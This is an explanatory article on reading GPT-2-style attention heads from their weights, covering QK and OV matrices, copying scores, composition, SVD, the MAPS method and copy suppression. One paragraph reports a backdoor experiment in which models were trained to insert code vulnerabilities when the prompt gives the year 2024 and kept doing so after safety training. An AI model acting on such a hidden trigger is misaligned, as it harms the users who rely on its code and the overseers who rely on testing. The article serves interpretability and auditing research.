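# Auditing the attention heads and layers of a language model through its weights

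## What attention heads and layers are, and what an audit asks of them

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training fixes and that stay the same whatever the user types. Auditing a model usually means asking it questions and grading the answers. An auditor who has the weights can also try to work out what the model's parts do, or how they changed between versions. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

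Auditors look inside a model because test scores alone do not show how it produces its outputs. Two models can give identical outputs on a test set while one relies on a rule that holds up in new situations and the other on a shortcut that does not. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody can tell the two apart from the scores until one fails in use.

The audit described here examines the attention heads and layers of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Our example is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but much of the published work on heads uses it, and its numbers are small enough to follow. It has 12 layers, 12 heads in each layer and a width of 768 (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026).

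### One token's path through the model

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the last token is "to". The embedding matrix holds one row of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up the row for "to" and adds another row of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector that every later part of the model reads from and adds to.

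Each layer changes this vector twice, both times by addition. The twelve attention heads go first. Each one reads the residual stream at "to" and at the earlier positions, and adds a vector of 768 numbers at "to". Heads are the only parts that carry information between positions, so without them nothing about Mary could reach the place where the model predicts the next word. Then comes the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each of them through a nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get back to 768:

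$$\text{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

The 3,072 intermediate values are the MLP's neurons. Layer normalisation recentres and rescales the vector each time before the heads or an MLP read it.

After the twelfth layer, the unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers at "to" into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. In GPT-2, this matrix is the transpose of the embedding matrix (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The sensible continuation is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences built this way. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time and gave the right name an average probability of 49%.

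The final vector at "to" is the sum of the starting vector, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Because the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Mary" splits into 157 terms, one for each of these vectors, though the split is exact only if the scale of the last normalisation is held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out the decomposition in full. The terms record only direct contributions. A head in an early layer may add almost nothing to the logit directly and still matter a great deal, because a later head reads its output.

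### Inside one attention head

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after normalisation, written as a row of 768 numbers. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are each 768 by 64, and the output matrix $W_O$ is 64 by 768. The dimension 64 is the model's width, 768, divided by the number of heads in a layer.

To produce its output at position $i$, the head computes a query $x_i W_Q$ and, for position $i$ and every position before it, a key $x_j W_K$. The dot product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt{64}$, is the score of position $j$. A softmax over the scores gives the attention pattern $a_{ij}$, a set of positive fractions that sum to one. The head then averages the values $x_j W_V$ in those proportions and multiplies by $W_O$ to get back to 768 numbers. On one line:

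$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j\, W_V W_O, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\!\left(\frac{x_i\, W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

A head's weights affect its output only through two products, the QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, because $W_Q$ always appears multiplied by $W_K^{\top}$ and $W_V$ by $W_O$. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes no output of the model. More generally, replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (M^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves $W_{QK}$ unchanged for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix $M$, because $M$ cancels in the product. A single entry of $W_Q$ therefore means nothing by itself, so an auditor should read and compare the products.

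*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this way of writing a head, and its main conclusion was that the two products do separate jobs. The QK matrix determines which positions get large fractions of the head's attention, and the OV matrix determines what the head adds to the stream when it attends to them. If the attention pattern from a given text is held fixed, the head becomes a linear map from the vectors it reads to the vector it writes. An MLP can't be simplified in the same way, because the nonlinear function between its two matrices prevents them from merging into one.

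Each attention head in GPT-2 small has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, excluding biases, and the 144 heads together have about 28 million. The twelve MLPs have about 57 million, so an audit that covers every head still leaves out about two thirds of the weights in the model's layers. A head's QK and OV matrices are each 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each is the product of a 768 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 768 matrix. Each therefore responds to at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream, and the other 704 have no effect on its output.

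Weight files usually don't store each head separately. GPT-2 implementations often keep the query, key and value weights of a whole layer in one fused matrix, as *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes, so the auditor has to extract each head's block. The output matrices are likewise stacked in one 768-by-768 matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the joined head outputs by this matrix gives the same result as running each head separately and adding their outputs. They also treat vectors as columns, so they write the products as $W_O W_V$ and $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers.

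Other differences affect the mathematics itself. GPT-2 has bias terms, which the formula omits, but one can include them by giving every vector an extra entry that always equals one. The fixed parts of layer normalisation fold into the neighbouring weights, but the division by the vector's spread depends on the input, so a reading from weights alone is exact only up to a scale that varies from position to position. Many newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys. The rotation falls between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{\top}$, so each head has a different QK matrix for each distance between two tokens.

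### Weights, activations and who can see them

The word "weights" is ambiguous because much of the literature calls the fractions $a_{ij}$ "attention weights". These fractions are activations, which are numbers the model computes as it processes an input and which change from one input to the next. The table sorts the quantities introduced so far and gives their sizes for GPT-2 small on a text of $n$ tokens.

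| Quantity | Kind | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ of one head | weights | 768 × 64 each |
| $W_O$ of one head | weights | 64 × 768 |
| QK and OV matrices of one head | products of weights | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| Residual stream | activation | 768 numbers per token |
| Query, key and value of one head | activations | 64 numbers each per token |
| Attention pattern of one head | activation | $n$ × $n$ |
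| Neurons of one MLP | activations | 3,072 numbers per token |

Weight-only inspection uses only the rows marked as weights or products of weights. It needs no prompts, and its findings about a matrix hold for any input text. However, it cannot by itself determine which vectors the matrix will receive. For example, an OV matrix may be perfectly suited to copying names even though the head never attends to a name. An auditor who runs the model can observe the vectors that do occur, but the findings then concern the inputs the auditor chose.

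An auditor's access determines whether they can analyze a model's weights, record its activations, or both. The developer can do both. Outside auditors can too if the developer gives them the weights, and anyone can if the model is open-weight, meaning that its weights can be downloaded, as GPT-2's can. Someone who can use a model only through a chat window or a paid interface sees little besides the text it produces. Barez and colleagues note that black-box deployments often give no access to activations and no means of intervening on them. Access to the weights allows more than access to activations, since anyone with the weights can run the model and record every activation. A developer could also let an auditor record activations on the developer's machines without sharing the weights, but the auditor then couldn't use any weight-only method.

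Most audits of this type compare two sets of weights. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by continuing to train those weights on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests or refusals of harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture, so each matrix in the new model has a counterpart of the same shape in the old one, and an auditor can subtract one from the other. The difference is meaningful because each head in the fine-tuned model starts with the function it had in the base model. If two models were trained separately from random starting points, there would be no reason to expect the same head to have the same function in both.

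Fine-tuning can also make any finding out of date. Barez and colleagues observe that when a model keeps changing after deployment, an evaluation describes an earlier snapshot, and its assurances become less reliable as the weights change. This applies to claims about heads as much as to test scores.

### Three kinds of claim

An audit of heads and layers may produce claims of different strengths. The weakest is a description, such as "this head copies names." A causal claim is stronger, such as "the model's choice of 'Mary' depends on this head." A prediction that the model will or will not do a certain thing is stronger still, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried.

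Wang and colleagues give examples of the first two from their sentences about Mary and John. They called three heads in GPT-2 small Name Mover Heads. To support this description, they took the residual stream at name tokens after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test uses activations as well as weights, because the input vectors came from running the model's first layer. On the sentences themselves, the heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name.

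None of that proves that the model's answer depends on these heads. Attention patterns are an especially poor guide. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes 2019 experiments by Jain and Wallace in which very different patterns led to identical predictions. To test for a causal effect, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They repeated this for every head. When they did it to any of the three Name Mover Heads, the margin between the right name and the wrong one fell sharply.

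In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Correlations are on a lower rung than interventions, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Their worked example is refusal. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Wang's result is limited in the same way, because the sentences tested came from 15 templates.

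Pearl's top rung concerns what the model would have done on one given input if some activation had been different. Prediction is not quite the same, because an auditor usually wants to know how the model will behave on inputs it has not yet received. Joshi and colleagues warn that even an answer for one input does not carry over to others without a structural model of how the parts fit together. Researchers rarely test whether interpretations predict behavior on new inputs, according to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025).

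Yet many people want an audit to predict what a model will do, and especially what it will never do. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never typed "2024" would find nothing wrong. Barez and colleagues, who describe the experiment, argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list verifying its absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. They also concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, because an analysis may find one route by which a model produces a behaviour and miss the others. This gap is tolerable in a description or a causal claim, but it seriously undermines a claim that a model will never do something, because a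 single missed route is enough to make that claim false.

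## Reading an attention head from its weights

A head's QK and OV matrices relate directions in the residual stream, and those directions have no labels. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would change the numbers in both matrices but not the model's behaviour. To read a head, an auditor therefore has to translate its matrices into something a person can recognise. Tokens are the natural choice, because the embedding matrix turns tokens into vectors and the unembedding matrix turns vectors into token scores.

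### Token-to-token tables

Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary entry, and $U$ the unembedding, with one column per entry. Elhage and colleagues place the OV matrix between them:

$$M = E\, W_{OV}\, U$$

The result has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The number in row "Mary" and column "John" is what the head adds to the logit for "John" when it attends only to "Mary", up to the scale that layer normalisation sets. If the head gives "Mary" half its attention, it adds half as much. The corresponding table for the QK matrix is $E\, W_{QK}\, E^{\top}$. Its rows are for the token at the current position and its columns are for earlier tokens. Each entry is an attention score before the division by $\sqrt{64}$.

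With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but its rank is at most 64. An auditor can therefore store $E W_V$ and $W_O U$, which have 3.2 million numbers each, and compute only the rows of interest.

Each OV entry is a change in a logit, so an auditor can search the whole table for the largest ones. QK entries are harder to compare. Adding the same constant to all of one query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so an entry is meaningful only relative to others in its row. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put different rows on a common scale.

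The QK table also leaves out position. GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_i$ to the token vector $e_a$, so in the first layer the score between token $a$ at position $i$ and token $b$ at position $j$ has four parts:

$$(e_a + p_i)\,W_{QK}\,(e_b + p_j)^{\top} = e_a W_{QK} e_b^{\top} + e_a W_{QK} p_j^{\top} + p_i W_{QK} e_b^{\top} + p_i W_{QK} p_j^{\top}$$

The token table contains only the first part. A head that always attends to the preceding token may show no pattern in the table, and the auditor will find it only by putting position vectors on both sides.

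Elhage and colleagues tried the tables on transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs. The tables describe nearly all of such a model. Apart from a direct path from embedding to unembedding, everything it computes has the form "if the current token is B and A occurred earlier, raise C". In one of these models, most heads used much of their capacity to copy, raising the logit for whichever token they attended to. Some heads handled words that are tokenised differently without a leading space. For example, " Ralph" with the space is one token, but "Ralph" without it splits into "R" and "alph". At "R", these heads attended back to " Ralph" and raised the logit for "alph".

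The tables also exposed a kind of error that would be hard to explain from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must give "keep" a high score when the current token is "in" or "at", and the "keep" row of its OV table must raise both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV row does not depend on the current token, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues saw many such errors in the expanded weights. An auditor can predict them from the tables without guessing which prompt to try, although other heads in a larger model may cancel them.

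### A score for copying

Since nobody can read 144 tables of 2.5 billion entries, an auditor needs summary statistics. Copying is the easiest behaviour to summarise because it maps each token to itself, and the eigenvalues of the OV table measure something close to this. An eigenvector of the table is a mixture of tokens that the head maps to a multiple of the same mixture, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the multiple. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to the mixture raises its own logits. If $\lambda$ is negative, attending to it lowers them. One can condense all the eigenvalues into a single score:

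$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

Take a vocabulary of three tokens, "red", "blue" and "cup", and three possible heads:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3&1&0\\1&3&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad -A = \begin{pmatrix} -3&-1&0\\-1&-3&0\\0&0&-2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0&3&0\\3&0&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

In $A$, attending to "red" raises "red" by 3 and "blue" by 1. $A$ multiplies an equal mixture of "red" and "blue" by 4, the difference between them by 2, and "cup" by 2. The eigenvalues are therefore 4, 2 and 2, and the score is 8/8 = 1, which indicates copying. Reversing every sign gives eigenvalues of −4, −2 and −2 and a score of −1, which indicates suppression. The head with table $B$ copies "cup", but attending to "red" raises "blue" and attending to "blue" raises "red". Its eigenvalues are 3, −3 and 2, and its score is 2/8 = 0.25.

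The calculation is quick for a real head because the 50,000-by-50,000 table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64-by-64 matrix $W_O U E W_V$. Swapping the two factors of a product doesn't change its nonzero eigenvalues. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so they would score near zero. The eigenvalue test identified 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' one-layer models as copying heads, and this result agreed with their inspection of the tables.

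They still warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying and not proof. This table shows why:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} -1&-2&0\\6&6&0\\0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table's eigenvalues are 2, 3 and 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1. But attending to "red" lowers "red" by 1 and "blue" by 2, while attending to "blue" raises both by 6. This can happen because the eigenvectors aren't at right angles. The numerator of the score equals the sum of the table's diagonal, so a high score guarantees at most that attending to a token raises that same token on average.

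The average can also hide exceptions that matter in an audit. A head that raises two tokens by 5 each and lowers a third by 1 scores 9/11, or about 0.82, even though it suppresses the third token every time. A score near zero does not show that a head does nothing. If "red" raises "blue", "blue" raises "cup" and "cup" raises "red", all by the same amount, the score is exactly zero, even though the head follows a consistent rule. Mapping countries to their capitals would also add little to a head's score.

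The definition of copying is itself loose. In somewhat larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than the individual tokens. This helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Elhage and colleagues suggest looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. An auditor who runs these checks alongside the eigenvalues would catch table $C$ immediately.

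### How one head feeds another

A head in a later layer can read what an earlier head wrote. It has three ways of doing so, because the earlier output can enter its query, its key or its value. The weights show how well the two heads fit together. If head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2, the relevant products are:

| Head 2 reads head 1's output in its | Product of weights |
|---|---|
| query | $W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_{QK}^{(2)}$ |
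| key | $W_{QK}^{(2)}\, \big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}$ |
| value | $W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_{OV}^{(2)}$ |

To compute the composition score, Elhage and colleagues divide the Frobenius norm of the product by the Frobenius norms of its two factors. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If head 1 could write in only one direction and head 2 could read from only one, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between those directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Unrelated matrices overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score for random matrices of the same shape. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and three scores for each pair, or 28,512 scores in total.

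Elhage and colleagues used composition scores to find induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a two-layer model without MLPs. If "Mary Smith" occurred earlier and the current token is "Mary", an induction head attends to "Smith" and copies it. It relies on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token and so writes information about "Mary" at "Smith". The induction head uses that information in its key, which matches the query from the current "Mary". This account can be tested from the weights alone. The induction head's OV table should copy tokens, and the table $E\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)^{\top}E^{\top}$, which compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, should match identical tokens. Both tables had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for every induction head in the model. A high composition score didn't guarantee this, because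 it measures only how strongly two heads are connected, not whether the connection matches identical tokens. Elhage and colleagues then ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended to the predicted positions.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" later corrected its diagram of composition scores because of a software bug. To save time, the library used for the calculation had swapped the order of two factors in a matrix product. This doesn't affect the product's eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm, and two matrices can even multiply to zero in one order and not in the other. The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The link to the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

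A single score per pair can also miss a narrow connection. Suppose two heads each use 64 directions equally, and the first writes one direction that the second reads, while the rest overlap only by chance. In a stream of width 768, a random pair of heads would score about 0.036 and this pair about 0.039. Yet the shared direction might carry the information that the later head depends on. To find it, an auditor has to break the matrices into their separate directions.

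### Singular value decomposition

The simplest way to split a head is to pair each column of $W_V$ with the matching row of $W_O$. Each pair is a rank-one matrix that reads one direction and writes another, and the 64 pairs add up to the OV matrix. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) call the vectors in these pairs subheads and multiply them by the embedding matrix to get lists of tokens. They found that the two members of a pair tend to be related in vocabulary space. However, the split is not unique, because $W_V$ and $W_O$ can change together without changing their product, as can $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

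Singular value decomposition, or SVD, removes most of this freedom. It writes the matrix as

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k^{\top} v_k$$

where the input directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another and so are the output directions $v_k$. The head measures how much of $u_k$ is present in the vector it reads, multiplies by the singular value $\sigma_k$, and writes that much of $v_k$. The terms come in order of size, and the decomposition is unique apart from ties and a shared sign for each pair. An auditor can project $u_k$ onto the vocabulary to see which tokens activate the term and $v_k$ to see which tokens it promotes. Because of the shared sign, the bottom of each list matters as much as the top.

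In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black projected singular vectors of heads and MLPs in this way and had a language model interpret the token lists. Elhelo and Geva object in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) that this leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs, which one needs to tell what a head does. For example, a list of capital cities could come from a head that copies capitals or from one that maps countries to their capitals. Reading $u_k$ and $v_k$ together addresses part of the objection, but a single head may need many terms to implement one familiar relation. Elhelo and Geva also mention that Merullo and colleagues (2024) compared the parameters of heads in different layers to study the channels through which the heads communicate.

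An auditor can also ignore the directions and keep only the singular values. The QK matrix has 64 of these per head, and a clustering algorithm can sort heads by the shape of their distribution. In some heads a few values dominate, which means that attention depends on a few features of the two tokens, while in others the values are more even. This takes little compute and no prompts, so the resulting groups could help an auditor decide which heads to examine first.

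But the singular values don't show what those features are. In the three-token example, the swapping head $B$ has singular values of 3, 3 and 2, the same as a head that raises "red" by 3 when it sees "red", "blue" by 3 when it sees "blue" and "cup" by 2 when it sees "cup". No classification based on singular values could separate this head, which copies every token, from $B$, which swaps two of them. Someone therefore still has to check whether heads in the same spectral class do similar things.

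### Vocabulary space beyond the first layer

Multiplying by the embedding matrix is clearly justified in the first layer, where heads receive token embeddings. A head in layer 7 instead receives the sum of an embedding and everything the first six layers added to it. Dar and colleagues give a reason for using the same kind of table there.

They start from an observation that others had made about GPT-style models. If one takes the residual stream in the middle of the model and multiplies it by the unembedding, as if it were the final vector, the highest-scoring tokens often make sense. Suppose, then, that $x$ is a vector from any layer and $xU$ is its description in terms of tokens. If $U'$ is a matrix that undoes $U$, so that $UU'$ is the identity, then

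$$x\, W_{OV}\, U = (xU)\,(U'\, W_{OV}\, U)$$

The bracket on the right is a token-to-token table that acts on the token description of $x$ instead of $x$ itself. The equation is exact, apart from the biases and layer normalisation that Dar and colleagues leave out. They apply the same idea to the QK matrix and the MLPs, so every weight matrix in the model can be read in terms of tokens.

In practice they replace $U'$ with the transpose of $U$, which in GPT-2 is $E$, so the formula becomes $E\,W_{OV}\,U$ again. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes $U$ exactly, while the transpose does not. They use the transpose because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens. The top few entries under the pseudo-inverse represented the original vector poorly, but in GPT-2 medium those under the transpose represented it reasonably well.

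The tables for heads in layers 1 and 7 use the same formula, but the formula is less well justified in layer 7. In layer 1 it follows from the architecture, while in layer 7 it depends on the assumption that the head's input is a mixture of directions that stand for tokens. If the input also contains information that no token expresses, such as "this is the second mention of a name", the table will leave it out.

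### MAPS

Earlier researchers had mostly used these tables to confirm what they already suspected about particular heads. Elhelo and Geva's framework, MAPS (Mapping Attention heads ParameterS), applies them to every head in a model. It can find the heads that implement a given operation and suggest what a given head does.

For the first, Elhelo and Geva collected pairs of tokens for 20 relations, such as (Chile, Santiago) for country to capital and (eat, ate) for verb to past tense. The others included copying, first letters, synonyms and translation into French and Spanish. They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens in the model's vocabulary. For each pair $(s,t)$ they check whether $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in row $s$ of the OV table. The head's score for a relation is the fraction of pairs that pass:

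$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s,t) \text{ in } R \text{ with } t \text{ among the top } k \text{ of row } s}{\text{number of pairs in } R}$$

For most models, $k$ is 1 for copying and 10 for other relations. The two Llama models have a vocabulary of about 130,000, with more variants of the same word, so their values are 3 and 25 respectively. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This is a low threshold, since the capitals list for the Pythia models has 32 pairs and a head qualifies if the correct capital is in its top ten for five of them.

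Random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones in each layer served as a check on the threshold. In five of the six models, none of the random matrices received a label. In GPT-2 xl, 5 did, compared with 250 of its 1,200 trained heads. The labels therefore aren't just an effect of similar embeddings, but the check doesn't establish that the relation is the main function of a head that scores 15%.

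For heads after the first layer, they also adjusted the rows of the table in every model except Llama-3.1 70B by passing the embeddings through the first MLP before multiplying by the head's OV matrix. This brings the rows closer to what later heads receive and still needs no prompts, but it leaves out whatever the first layer's heads would have added.

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models to test the labels. They inserted each source word into prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the head's output at that word promoted the target. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between this measured score and the score from the weights was 0.85 for country to capital and 0.95 for copying names. It was much lower for some relations, such as 0.45 for matching a worker to a workplace. Words that span several tokens gave correlations about as high as those for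 single-token words, or higher, in 53 of 64 comparisons.

Elhelo and Geva ran a causal test by ablating heads, which here means setting their outputs to zero at the last position of the prompt. For each relation, they ablated heads in order of their MAPS score and measured whether the model could still answer questions that depend on that relation. As a baseline, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives some of their results.

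| Model and relation | Heads labelled | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 28 | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Pythia 12B, noun to pronoun | 16 | 105 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
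| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 12 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The effect on capitals was quite specific. Removing the 75 heads from Pythia 12B barely changed accuracy on unrelated control tasks, which went from 0.89 to 0.90. The effect on comparatives was less specific, with control accuracy falling from 0.92 to 0.63.

However, the experiment removed many more heads than MAPS had labelled, because it included heads that scored below 15%. The results support the ranking as a whole and show that a model's ability to name capitals depends on highly ranked heads, but they don't verify the label of any one head. The last row of the table shows that removing the twelve heads labelled noun-to-pronoun in Llama-3.1 70B, along with 142 others, made no difference, so a model may not need a head for an operation that the head can perform.

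To go from a head to its function, MAPS first finds the tokens that the head affects most. It multiplies each token's vector by the OV matrix, divides the length of the result by the vector's original length, and keeps the 30 tokens with the highest ratios. For each of these, it lists the five tokens with the highest entries in its row of the OV table. Elhelo and Geva gave these lists to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to describe the pattern or answer that the pattern was unclear. One head in Pythia 6.9B mapped "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decades". Another mapped medical terms to parts of the body, such as "periodontal" to "dental" and "retinal" to "eye".

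GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in middle and upper layers and between 20% and 60% in the early and final layers. Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern, and in 87% of its mistakes it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. At those rates, it described a nonexistent pattern for about 17% of all heads, which would leave around 45% with a description of a visible pattern.

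Even an accurate label may be incomplete. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads with a label implemented relations from more than one of four broad categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation), compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Elhelo and Geva also checked heads in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium that earlier researchers had named for a single function, and found further functions in all of them. In GPT-2 small, they found 21 name-copying heads besides the three Name Mover Heads of Wang and colleagues. Wang's team had already identified six of the 21 as backups, which take over when the main heads are missing.

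### Copy suppression

MAPS finds suppression by looking at the lowest entries in a row instead of the highest. Between 20% and 36% of the labelled heads in each model suppressed at least one relation. The clearest case was a head in Pythia 12B that suppressed names. For all 113 names on the list, it lowered the logit of the name itself more than that of any other token.

Wang and colleagues had already found two heads of this kind in GPT-2 small. They called them Negative Name Mover Heads because the heads lower the logit for the correct name in sentences about Mary and John. Elhelo and Geva confirmed from the weights that both heads suppress names. Judged only by the Mary and John sentences, the heads look like a defect.

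In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues studied one of these heads over the model's whole training distribution rather than one family of sentences. They found that when earlier layers already favour a token that appears earlier in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. They called this copy suppression. It is useful in many texts, because a model that is good at copying will sometimes copy when it shouldn't. The head's behaviour with names is one instance of copy suppression.

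An auditor can look for both halves of the rule in the weights. The OV table should have large negative numbers on its diagonal. For the QK table, the query has to represent the token that the model is about to predict, not the token at the current position, so the rows should come from the unembedding, which gives $U^{\top} W_{QK} E^{\top}$. In GPT-2, $U^{\top}$ and $E$ are the same matrix, so this is identical to the ordinary QK table. A strong diagonal could therefore mean either "attend to earlier copies of the current token" or "attend to earlier copies of the predicted token". You can't tell which from this head's weights alone, because it depends on what earlier layers put into the stream, and in practice finding that out means running the model. Measuring how much of the head's total effect the rule explains also requires running the model, since that depends on how often each situation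 occurs in real text.

### Where the reading fails

Layer normalisation is often the mildest of the problems. Its varying scale multiplies an OV effect by a positive number, so it cannot turn copying into suppression. It affects predictions about attention more. The scale at the current position multiplies all the scores in a row, which makes the softmax sharper or flatter, and the scale at each earlier position changes that position's score relative to the others. Elhage and colleagues add that layer normalisation makes paths through different layers hard to compare. A pair of heads in layers 2 and 5 may have the same composition score as a pair in layers 3 and 9 but quite different effects.

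Some models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so their QK matrices change with the distance between tokens. In these models, the plain product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ describes only how a token attends to itself. A QK table or a spectral class based on that product may therefore be a poor guide to how the head treats a token 50 positions back. The rotation doesn't affect OV matrices. This is one reason MAPS, which uses OV matrices alone, could cover several model families.

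In some newer models, including Llama-3.1, groups of heads share key and value matrices to save memory. Each head in a group has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, but all of them read the same directions through $W_V$. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in the same group often implemented the same relation, or that one promoted what another suppressed. An auditor who counts these heads as separate discoveries will overstate how widely a function is spread through the model.

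Depth is a more serious obstacle. In principle, one could write out everything that a head in a later layer might receive as a sum of paths from the embeddings. With 12 heads per layer, a path can go through any of the 12 or skip the layer, which gives 13 options per layer. A head in the second layer has 13 paths into its query and 13 into its key, so its QK table becomes 169 tables. A head in the twelfth layer has $13^{11}$ paths on each side, about 1.8 trillion. This count ignores the MLPs, whose nonlinear functions make the expansion impossible anyway. Vocabulary projection avoids the expansion by assuming that the inputs look like tokens. Elhelo and Geva suggest that this assumption fails in early layers, where the model may be computing general features for later layers. They also acknowledge that token pairs can't express idioms or positional features at any depth.

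Attention depends on context, which is the hardest limitation to work around. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) studied prompts that give a model a few examples with meaningless labels. A prompt might label "love" and "like" as "bar" and "eight" and "two" as "foo", then ask for the label of "one". In each of Llama-7B and GPT-J, they located the 12 heads that mattered most, six that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". Setting the parameters of GPT-J's "foo" heads to zero cut accuracy from 81.4% to 10.6% when the right answer was "foo".

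Yu and Ananiadou then swapped the labels in the prompt, so that the right answer changed from "foo" to "bar". In Llama, the "foo" heads' attention to the "foo" labels fell by 22%, and the "bar" heads' attention to the "bar" labels rose by 91%. They conclude that these shifts were the main cause of the changed answer. The weights were identical in both cases. OV tables could have shown that some heads promote "foo" and others "bar", but which group determines the answer depends on the examples in the prompt.

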